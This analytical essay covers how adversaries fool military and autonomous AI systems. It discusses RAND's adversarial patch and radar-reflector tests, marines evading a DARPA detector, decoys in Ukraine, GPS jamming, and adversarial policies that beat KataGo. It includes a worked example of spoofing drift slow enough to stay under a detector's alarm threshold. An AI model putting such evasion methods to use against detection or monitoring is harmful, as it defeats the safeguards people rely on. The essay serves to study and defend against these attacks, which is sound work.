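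How subtle an attack has to be depends largely on whether a person will also see the image. In IEEE Spectrum in 2020, the philosopher David Danks recommended keeping people involved in the use of military AI, since nobody would mistake a turtle for a rifle. But surveillance systems collect more images than people can check, and some sensors may discard the original before anyone sees it. An opponent can then use any pattern that works, however conspicuous. If an analyst does look, a strange pattern on a vehicle's roof may give it away, and a plywood tank has to deceive both the analyst and the machine.

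## Does deception of machine perception work in the field?

A deception protects something in war only if it works despite distance and movement and the enemy acts on the resulting mistake. Few published cases cover both conditions. In the most careful test, printed patterns stopped working once a drone climbed above about 100 feet. In a less careful test, marines evaded an experimental detector with tricks such as hiding under a cardboard box. Reports from Ukraine mostly describe attempts to deceive people, and those that suggest a machine was the target don't include a record of what it detected.

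### RAND's experiments on hiding a vehicle

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied whether an enemy could use adversarial examples to hide a valuable vehicle from US forces. RAND, an American research organisation, published their study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, in 2022. The researchers imagined a US system that searches with cameras, radar and intercepted radio speech, and passes its detections to people for confirmation. The enemy can't alter data inside US networks, so it has to change the vehicle or its signals. The study left out decoys because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference, so its conclusions cover only hiding.

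The first experiment measured how much an attacker needs to know. The researchers trained a small classifier on a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cars, dogs and ships. It labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. They then altered the images with the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. To simulate an attacker without access to the real model, they calculated the changes on a substitute.

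| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing would get 10% right, so even the least informed attacker made the classifier almost useless. Secrecy may have helped so little partly because the attacker's training pictures closely resembled the defender's. When the researchers blurred the attacker's pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%.

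They also tested a defence in which the owner trains several models on separate parts of the data and replaces the one in use if an enemy steals it. With three models, each had only a third of the data, and accuracy under a black-box attack fell to between 10% and 12%, leaving the spare models weaker than the single model they were supposed to protect.

In that experiment, the attacker could change every pixel of a digital file. For a more realistic test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They designed adversarial patches with full knowledge of three detectors. When they added the patches digitally to each detector's own image collection, detection rates fell to nearly zero.

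Printed patches on the real Jeep had much less effect. They confused the detectors at low altitude, and sample images from 100 feet show two detectors identifying the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly, and the effect disappeared.

The result is harder to interpret because the detectors were poorly matched to the scene. Two were trained on satellite images of built-up areas, and one of them often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The researchers also described the physical results without giving detection rates. Still, the patches failed at a height any small drone can reach, even though the attacker had every advantage in designing them.

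Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding a vehicle from a distant surveillance aircraft might take patches the size of football fields. But the number of pixels the pattern fills matters more than distance, because such an aircraft carries a much longer lens than a small drone. If a detector can recognise a vehicle from a few dozen pixels, a pattern on the roof fills too few of them to have much effect, whatever the distance. RAND therefore recommended detectors that recognise targets at the smallest possible size.

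Printed patterns don't affect radar, so the researchers tried a different method against synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed picture. A corner reflector, made of three metal faces, sends the radar pulse back and appears as a bright spot. The researchers simulated reflectors a foot wide and added them to radar images of military vehicles, but did not test real ones. Reflectors on the vehicles cut the detector's mean average precision, which measures how well it finds and correctly names vehicles, from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored the score to 56%.

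That recovery covers only one round of attack and defence. RAND tested the retrained detector with a reflector in the same position, at the centre of the vehicle, but an opponent could next change the number, size or placement of reflectors. RAND expected that large enough reflectors could hide a whole scene, but did not test this. It still considered reflectors a poor choice, because bright spots attract attention and might prompt the enemy to send a camera.

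In the speech experiment, crude methods worked better than a sophisticated one. A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% with a calculated adversarial change, 56% with added static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. However, the adversarial change was at a disadvantage because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, not speaker identification software.

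RAND concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies, because ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. The Jeep test supports this conclusion for printed patterns seen from the air, although it used only one method of making patches and three detectors with the same basic design.

### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argued that a nearly perfect patch would fail against video. If a patch works in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector will see the vehicle on average once every

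1 / (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

They thought a program could track the vehicle accurately from these brief detections. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as if the patch could fail separately in each of the 30 frames captured every second.

Successive frames are too similar to count as independent tests of a patch. A vehicle travelling at 20 mph moves about 30 centimetres between frames, and the drone films it from almost the same angle in the same light. A patch that works in one frame will very probably work in the next.

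To see how much this matters, suppose each success or failure lasts for b frames before the patch gets a new chance to fail. It still works in 99% of frames overall, but the average time between exposures becomes b / (30 × 0.01) seconds. The chance of staying hidden for T seconds is

0.99^(30T/b)

| How long each result lasts | Average time between exposures | Hidden for 10 seconds | Hidden for 1 minute | Hidden for 10 minutes |
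|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | 5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 90% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 99% | 94% | 55% |

RAND's 3.3 seconds is therefore close to the best case for the drone's owner. If results last even one second, a vehicle that needs a minute to cross open ground has a better than even chance of crossing unseen. A drone that stays overhead for ten minutes will still almost certainly detect the vehicle.

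Similarity between frames makes exposures rarer but longer, and a longer exposure is easier for the drone to exploit. A single detection may be a false alarm, and a vehicle travelling at 20 mph will have moved 30 metres by the next one, 3.3 seconds later. Thirty detections in a row give the drone a much firmer track.

The tracking software also has to keep earlier detections. RAND cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, an accident with no adversary. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. It discarded her previous positions each time, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

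### The marines and the DARPA detector

A group of US marines had much more success than RAND's patches. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The US military's research agency, DARPA, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, DARPA challenged them to touch the robot without being detected.

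All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and one walked holding a fir tree he had stripped in front of him. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that he could hear them giggling the whole way.

The marines deceived the machine but not the people watching. This account rests on Root's recollection and includes no published test data. Futurism notes that the date of the test is unclear, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. Eight successes are also a small sample. If the marines' attempts were independent, a detector that caught 31% of such intruders would miss all eight about one time in 20. Some marines worked in pairs, so the attempts were not fully independent.

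Even so, the somersaults are a good example of errors that persist from frame to frame. Rolling 300 metres must take minutes. At 30 frames a second, a detector with an independent 1% chance of recognising the marines in each frame would have found them within seconds. Their posture was probably unlike the detector's training examples in every frame, so more frames didn't make detection more likely. The account doesn't give the number of frames the system needed before it raised an alarm.

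The marines' methods also depended less on fine detail than RAND's patches did. A printed pattern becomes harder for a camera to make out with distance, but a box or a tree changes the whole outline of the person behind it. The marines needed no gradient or copy of the model. They knew what the detector had learned because they had supplied its training data, whereas a real enemy would have to guess.

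Some of these tricks work only if the machine is guarding alone, since a person with a rifle could easily shoot a somersaulting soldier. DARPA could also have added boxes, trees and somersaults to the training data, but Scharre objects that there will always be other unusual cases, and that people facing such a system will look for them.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellite pictures showed tyres on the wings and bodies of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with stored images, though some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect against explosions. Ukraine had recently begun using missiles with imaging infrared seekers. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers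 on the tarmac, most likely to draw such weapons away from real aircraft.

TWZ's headline presents this explanation as confirmed by the US military, but the official it relied on was less specific. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something many computer vision models have difficulty with (CSIS event transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). She did not mention Russia, name a missile or describe a strike that missed in that passage. Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some models, but it doesn't establish that they have ever confused a weapon.

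Aircraft covered in tyres have been hit. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from trucks near several Russian air bases. Ukraine said the attack destroyed or damaged more than 40 aircraft (Burrows, 2025, *Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases is lesson for West*). According to The Insider, the aircraft had little protection apart from tyres. Vialko quotes a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman who concluded, as the article's title puts it, that *Painted planes and tires couldn't save Russia's bombers*. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* describes at least four Su-34 jets destroyed on the ground despite their tyres.

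These losses show that tyres failed against machine perception only if software steered the drones on their final approach. If a pilot did, the attack is not evidence of whether tyres work against an image-matching missile. The Spiderweb drones were first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally flies by watching the camera's picture, and tyres would not hide a bomber from a pilot. However, United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that AI trained on aircraft at a museum in Poltava helped the drones recognise their targets. The published successes also leave out any missiles that may have missed.

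Moore cited the tyres as a reason to retrain models faster. If a command needs six months to teach its model about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted users in the field to be able to label new images and retrain a model without an engineer. Her host, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics change that often.

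Suppose an enemy changes the covering every 30 days, and each time the model fails until its owner retrains it. The model is out of date 23% of the time if retraining takes a week, and never catches up if it takes six months. This assumes that the owner notices each change at once, which is unlikely when the covering hides aircraft, because a missed aircraft produces no alarm. Zhang and colleagues thought that discovering such an attack would depend partly on luck and on how often people checked the images.

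### Dummies and decoys in Ukraine

Decoys are easier to discover than hidden targets because a drone that attacks a decoy may film the result. RAND noted that the deceived side can immediately add these mistakes to its training data. A successful decoy can therefore help that side recognise the next one, if someone examines the footage.

In November 2026, Russian forces set up mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that the figures imitated the small air defence teams that protect Russian supply routes from drones. Analysts at Exilenova+, the channel that published the footage, called this "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones". This is an inference about Russian intentions, and the report doesn't describe a drone attacking a mannequin. The mannequins might equally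 deceive a human pilot looking at a blurred picture.

In a case from December 2026, the deception was clearly aimed at people. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reports that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy of a Russian mobile launcher. According to the brigade, Russian troops leave such dummies in view near carefully hidden real weapons. When a weapon fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for it, and the Russians hope they will find the dummy first and stop looking.

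The brigade also described a wrecked tank that Russian troops had camouflaged to look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a better-hidden shelter nearby. Both tricks are what Whaley called decoying, and the operators recognized both. Published accounts of dummies will tend to overrepresent failed deceptions, because a unit that still believes it destroyed a real launcher won't report that it was deceived.

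The same method could work on a machine. The detector makes an error if it classifies the dummy as a real target, but the error is more serious if the drone then attacks the dummy or moves on without searching further. Testing this requires a complete system, including its rules for choosing targets and ending a search, because a detector's score on single images doesn't measure those decisions.

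Some decoys imitate signals instead of shapes. For example, Russia sends unarmed drones that look like armed ones on radar. *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence* (Safronov, 2026) describes an Estonian company's new device that imitates the radio signals of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. The announcement is evidence that the company expects demand, but not that the device has deceived anyone.

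### A false radio call near Pokrovsk

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Édouard Maurin, who served with Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk, gives unusually direct evidence of a deception that worked. Maurin describes a night in January 2025 when the command post did not know who held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day. Maurin knew the Russians were listening to the radio and called for help, pretending to be in the trench.

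Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker and checking the trench. The call had revealed that the Russians held the trench. Maurin's unit later used the same method to pretend it held certain positions while evacuating survivors from elsewhere.

We know the call deceived people because a participant watched them react. This is one person's account of one night, but the timing makes coincidence unlikely. The Russians may not have believed the call, but they took it seriously enough to check, which was enough to expose them.

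Maurin proposes extending such deception to the whole automated chain that detects, classifies and selects targets. This would depart from US doctrine as summarised by Ryan and Singer (2025) in *The Future of Deception in War*. Under that doctrine, planners try to deceive the enemy's decision maker and normally treat sensors only as a way to deliver the false story. The distinction between decision maker and sensor becomes less useful if software makes some of the decisions. Ryan and Singer describe a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 in which the deception was aimed at Russian soldiers. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play Ukrainian voices, and armed ground robots then attacked somewhere else.

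Maurin calls the idea that such deception would work on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and notes that people still do the targeting in some cases. Maurin also has a commercial interest in the idea, having founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys imitating military signals. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed machines in the US Army's new concept of operations.

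Maurin suggests judging a decoy by whether the enemy spends more to attack it than it cost, and by whether it gives the deceiver's forces more freedom to act. Neither measure requires access to the enemy's software, but neither can establish whether the decoy deceived a person or a program. A decoy that absorbs an expensive missile passes the first test whichever of them chose to fire. Maurin expects a new false signal to work best when the enemy first encounters it, and to lose its effect once the enemy has confirmed examples to train on.

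## What do jamming and false navigation signals do to autonomous vehicles?

Satellite navigation is easier to attack than a camera, which an opponent can deceive only by putting something in its view. Satellite signals are so weak that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming), which leaves a vehicle without a satellite position, or imitate them (spoofing), which gives it a wrong one. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the hit rate of an American guided shell from more than half to less than a tenth within months. Both armies now use drones that depend less on radio, including some that steer themselves to the target by camera.

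### How a vehicle finds its position

Navigation satellites, such as those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS), broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance. With a perfect clock, the receiver could work out its position from three distances. But a clock error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres, so the receiver needs a fourth satellite to work out that error too.

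Most vehicles also carry inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up these measurements to estimate how far the vehicle has moved. A radio jammer can't drown them out, because they don't rely on an outside signal, but their errors accumulate. If a sensor overstates acceleration by a constant amount b, the position error after t seconds is

½ × b × t²

An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration puts the vehicle's estimated position 18 metres off after one minute and 1,800 metres off after ten. Software therefore uses the inertial sensors to track movement from moment to moment and the satellite position to correct their drift.

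GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the ground, and a signal weakens with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 km from the vehicle is a thousand times closer than a satellite, so each watt it transmits arrives a million times stronger. The receiver can use the true signal's known pattern to pick it out of a good deal of noise, but a powerful jammer can still overwhelm it.

The most direct defence is an antenna with several elements. The receiver combines their outputs so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out while the satellites' signals remain. In the ideal case, an antenna with n elements can cancel jamming from n − 1 directions. An opponent can respond by adding jammers in other directions.

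### Lost signals and false signals

A vehicle can usually detect that it has lost the satellite signal. It can then continue on its inertial sensors for a while, land, or return to base. The mission may go unfinished, but the software at least has correct information about the vehicle's condition.

Spoofing is more dangerous than jamming because the vehicle continues to navigate as normal. If a false signal places a drone 100 metres east of where it is, the autopilot will steer 100 metres west to get back on course, so an opponent can redirect the drone. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports that Russian equipment in the Kaliningrad region jammed and spoofed GPS in November 2026, affecting the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones.

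Spoofing is also harder than jamming, because a spoofer has to imitate the satellite signals well enough for the receiver to accept the false ones, while a jammer only needs enough power to overwhelm the real ones. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, but encryption alone doesn't prevent jamming.

### Checking one position against another

Software can look for false signals by comparing the satellite position with the position it predicted from the vehicle's earlier movement. The two never match exactly, so the software has to judge whether the difference is larger than ordinary errors would produce. It calculates

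T = d² / σ²

Here d is the satellite position minus the predicted one, and σ² is the variance of that difference in normal conditions, meaning its average squared size. The software raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) describes this check as a test between two hypotheses, that the true error is zero and that it is not. If T stays below the threshold, there is too little evidence to conclude that an attack is happening, but one could still be under way.

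A drone flying in a straight line might compare its predicted position with its satellite position once a second. The prediction is typically off by 3 metres and the satellite position by 4. These errors are independent, so their variances add, giving σ² = 3² + 4² = 25. With a threshold of 9, the alarm sounds when the squared difference exceeds 9σ² = 225, which means the positions differ by more than 15 metres. Ordinary errors cause a false alarm about once in 370 checks, or every six minutes.

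If a spoofer suddenly moves the satellite position by 60 metres, T is 3,600 / 25 = 144, and the alarm sounds at once.

If the spoofer moves the false position by one metre a second, the software accepts each small difference as an ordinary error and uses it to correct the drone's estimated position. Given the sizes of the two errors, the best correction is 9/25, or 36%, of the difference. The gap between the predicted and false positions levels off at about 2.8 metres, where 36% of it equals the metre that the spoofer adds each second. It stays small because each prediction starts from an estimate that the false signal has already shifted. After a minute, the drone's estimate is wrong by 58 metres.

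| False signal | Gap between the positions | T, ignoring random errors | Chance of an alarm at each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0 | 0.3% |
| Sudden jump of 60 m | 60 m | 144 | Almost 100% |
| Drift of 5 m per second | 14 m | 7.7 | 41% |
| Drift of 1 m per second | 2.8 m | 0.3 | 0.7% |

Averaging the gap over many checks makes the spoofing easier to detect, because random errors cancel out while the spoofer's steady push remains. In this example, averaging would expose the drift of one metre a second in about 30 seconds, when the estimate would be nearly 30 metres off. A drift a tenth as fast would take almost 50 minutes to expose, and by then the error would be close to 300 metres. A slower drift can therefore do more damage, but the spoofer must keep the vehicle within range of the false signal for all that time.

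Published tests also show that false signals can take a long time to detect. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier method that needed 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres a second, by which time the false position had moved 75 metres. Another method, designed for cheap sensors in ground vehicles, took three minutes. The paper proposes comparing the phase of the satellite's radio wave instead of the calculated position, which makes the test much more sensitive.

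*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) reviews an experiment in which three phones reliably detected a strong spoofing signal using T. But T also rose when satellite signals were weak or bounced off nearby surfaces, as they do in a city. An owner who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms in such places also makes spoofing harder to detect.

A spoofer who knows how a receiver detects false signals can design an attack to beat that particular defence, which researchers call an adaptive attack. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) analyses a receiver that monitors its own clock error for unexpected changes, since a false signal tends to disturb it. The paper assumes that the spoofer will choose the settings that work best against this detector.

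### Excalibur and other guided weapons

Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to given coordinates. It relies on the same satellite signals as many autonomous vehicles, though it isn't autonomous in the Defense Science Board's sense because it doesn't choose among courses of action. It provides the best-documented case of jamming in war because Ukrainian researchers counted its hits.

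Russian jamming cut the share of Excalibur shells that hit their targets from more than 50% in early 2023 to below 10% over the next several months, according to a confidential Ukrainian assessment described in a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished. The assessment relied on direct visual observation. New York Times figures summarised by Kyiv Post, based on nearly 3,000 shells, show a fall from 55% in January to 6% in August.

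In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) told a committee of the US Congress that the rate had dropped from 70% to 6% in six weeks. He credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation. The Ukrainian assessment is better evidence of how fast the rate fell because it rests on recorded shots, though the fall may have been faster on one part of the front. The accounts give nearly the same final rate.

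Even the Ukrainian data is less reliable for the later months, when crews fired far fewer shells and observers missed many of the impacts. Crews had also largely stopped using Excalibur before the United States ended deliveries, partly because it needed time-consuming calculations and programming. The Japan Times (2024), citing two artillery commanders, also reports that the Ukrainian military stopped using the weapons that jamming had made ineffective.

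Other weapons held up better against jamming. Ukraine received JDAMs, kits that turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones, in February 2023. Within weeks, jamming was causing some to miss by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked US documents about the same problem. The manufacturer supplied an improved version in May, and Russia increased its jamming over the summer. The hit rate was lowest in July but was above 60% for much of the year.

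Nearly 90% of GBU-39s, small bombs dropped from aircraft, hit their targets, but a ground-launched version proved ineffective. The Pentagon's acquisition chief said that an adapted weapon, which experts took to be the ground-launched version, had failed for several reasons, including jamming, tactics and logistics. A low hit rate in the field therefore doesn't measure the effect of jamming alone.

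How much a navigation error matters also depends on the target. The Ukrainian officials said jamming could make rockets from HIMARS launchers miss by 50 feet or more. That may make little difference against a large depot, but a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water. Ukraine's command asked for older, unguided cluster rockets as an alternative, because jamming has no effect on them and they scatter bomblets over a wide area.

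The United States is taking much longer to replace Excalibur than Russia took to counter it. The U.S. Army has been upgrading Excalibur and its guidance kits for ordinary shells to resist jamming better. It is also paying for a new long-range shell that should stay accurate without GPS. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Tests General Atomics 155mm ERAP* (2026) reports that General Atomics, one of three competitors, announced a contract in June to demonstrate its version in flight. The army hopes to have the first shells ready for use by fiscal 2030 (Army Times, *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round*), which would be about seven years after Excalibur's hit rate collapsed.

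### Russia's glide bombs

Ukrainian jamming also sent Russian satellite-guided bombs off course, so Russia had to use many more of them for the same result, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Glide Bombs Are No Longer Precise*.

Russia responded by putting better antennas on its bombs. These had four elements at first, eight by March 2024 and 12 by April 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), which also cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that 16-element versions are in mass production. In the ideal case, a four-element antenna can cancel jamming from three directions and a 16-element antenna can cancel it from 15.

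Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty estimated the effect from satellite images. They assumed that bombs landing in open fields had mostly missed, and compared the number of craters elsewhere with the number expected if bombs fell at random. Near Selidovo in June 2025, they found 285 of 704 craters outside fields, 1.3 times the 218 expected by chance. In part of the Huliaipole area between May and July 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5.

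The ratio depends on the landscape as well as on accuracy, which weakens the comparison. Near Selidovo, 31% of randomly falling bombs would have landed outside fields, so the ratio there could not have exceeded 3.2 even if every bomb had landed outside them. The Huliaipole area must have less land outside fields, which raises the ratio for the same accuracy. But the landscape alone could explain a ratio of two only if no more than about 12% of the area lay outside fields. Accuracy probably did improve, but these figures don't show by how much. The journalists also didn't know where the Russians were aiming.

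The ratio fell slightly between May and July, and the journalists thought Ukrainian jamming might be adapting in turn.

### Drones and their radio links

Small attack drones are exposed to a different kind of jamming, which disrupts the radio link to their pilot. The pilot of a first-person-view drone can find the target without satellites but needs the link to receive the camera's picture and send commands. The link tends to weaken near the target, where the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers.

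According to figures cited in *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), 43% of missions with such drones hit something, about 31% failed because of jamming, and 10% failed because the warhead didn't explode. The figures come from a single pro-Ukrainian source, a June 2025 article, so they may not represent the whole front. If the jammed missions had succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been about 62%.

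Changing frequency can defeat a jammer for a while. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe how Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators for an operation near Pokrovsk, with drones using a frequency that Ukrainian jammers weren't set up to block. Several villages fell before the Ukrainians adapted. Patt estimates that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before its users have to reprogram or replace it. Patt also claims that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieve about 50% efficiency, while those that depend on a supplier struggle to reach 20%.

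Fibre-optic drones replace the radio link with a thin cable that they unwind as they fly. The cable carries the picture and commands, so Kaushal and Cranny-Evans call such drones immune to jamming. But it adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Every drone also still needs a pilot, so the cable doesn't make it any more autonomous.

Visual navigation uses camera images in place of satellite signals. Software compares the ground below with stored pictures, or estimates movement from how the scene shifts between frames. Cruise missiles have long used a related method. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Britain's Storm Shadow was less susceptible to jamming because it also matches the terrain below to an internal map. These methods need recognisable ground, so darkness, fog, fresh snow or open water can make them fail, depending on the sensor.

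### Steering the last kilometre by camera

With onboard terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen and software keeps the drone heading towards it, even if the link fails. *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, explains that engineers can add this to an ordinary drone by attaching a module, often a camera and a chip. Russia's Lancet attack drones were also using automated terminal guidance by around the end of 2023, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans.

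CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful engagements from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These broad, round ranges look like estimates from experience rather than results from a controlled trial. CSIS adds that the drones were not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expected them to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than hit a particular point on the target.

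How much terminal guidance improves a drone's chance of success depends heavily on the success rate without it. CSIS describes success as three to four times more likely with guidance, but a 75% success rate would be only about 1.7 times the 43% that Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite for ordinary drones. The crews, targets and definitions of success probably differed. Terminal guidance very likely helps under heavy jamming because the drone no longer needs a link at the moment it is most likely to lose it, but the fourfold figure may apply mainly to inexperienced pilots or badly jammed areas.

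Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that about 10,000 of Ukraine's drones had such guidance, or 0.5% of those it bought (Breaking Defense, 2025). She thought the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that these drones could not yet hit moving trucks, although developers may have solved that since.

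When a drone uses autonomy to escape jamming, its camera becomes the next point of attack. According to CSIS, recognition software extended the range at which a drone could identify a target from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in good conditions. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers a kilometre in 40 seconds. In that time, defenders gain little by jamming the control link, but they may still be able to use smoke, camouflage or decoys against the drone's vision system.

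Jamming is still somewhat useful even then, because it cuts off the pilot. A pilot with a working link might notice that the software had locked onto a dummy, or that civilians had walked into view, and steer the drone away. Without the link, the drone continues on its course. CSIS reports that the software can also detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, as long as its developers keep updating it.

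### Aircraft and ships near someone else's war

Jamming meant to stop attack drones also disrupts any other receiver that uses the same signals, including those in airliners. This is an exception to the rule that commercial systems seldom face an adversary. The attacker's gain is military and doesn't depend on disrupting the airline, so the airline can't discourage the attack by making itself a less profitable target.

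Aircraft are especially exposed because they fly high. A transmitter on the ground has a clear line of sight to an aircraft more than 300 km away at an altitude of 10 km, while hills, buildings and the curve of the earth shield most receivers on the ground. On 9 November 2026, GPS interference affected aviation in the Netherlands, far from the fighting. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, argues in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) that a Russian ship was probably the source.

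The scale of GPS interference is hard to measure. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, an average of about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. The two figures may measure different things, because one transmitter can disrupt many flights. Neither figure covers 2025 or 2026.

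Public interference maps are more current but indirect. *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026), an article on how people misread these maps, explains that they use data aircraft broadcast about themselves. The maps show where aircraft had trouble, which may be hundreds of kilometres from the transmitter, and they show little where few aircraft fly.

Ships face interference too, sometimes without any known link to a war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident involving seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach late on 29 January 2026. A ship's officers can fall back on radar, charts and the view from the bridge, and airline pilots have inertial sensors and radio beacons. A small delivery drone that carries only a satellite receiver and cheap inertial sensors has just the inertial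 sensors left when it loses the signal. At the sensor error used earlier, it would be 18 metres off course within a minute, enough to miss a landing pad.

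## How can an adversary exploit a system's learning and decisions?

An autonomous system can receive accurate data over a working link and still make a disastrous choice because of a fault in how it decides or in what it has learned. The best evidence of faulty decision-making comes from the board game Go, in which researchers trained a program that nearly always beats a superhuman Go program but loses to human amateurs. To study faults in learning, researchers have planted hidden faults in models and then tried to find them.

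### Opponents built to beat one system

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. Developers often train policies through self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. An adversarial policy is one trained to beat a particular system, and it doesn't need to be good at the task in general.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) trained such opponents for contests between simulated humanoid robots. The opponents won reliably, although their movements looked random and uncoordinated. They couldn't alter the victim's sensor data, so they won by behaving in ways that the victim's network handled badly. Further training protected a victim against the opponent it had met, but repeating the method produced a new opponent that could beat it.

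Those robots were not very skilled, so a stronger system might have resisted. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search program then explores possible continuations, and the more it explores, the better KataGo plays. With about 4,000 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

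The adversary started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run KataGo on any position but did not use its internal parameters, so the attack falls between black-box and white-box.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

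They repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

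This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search. Against the original version, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move and 72% when it used ten million, although the second figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

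Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

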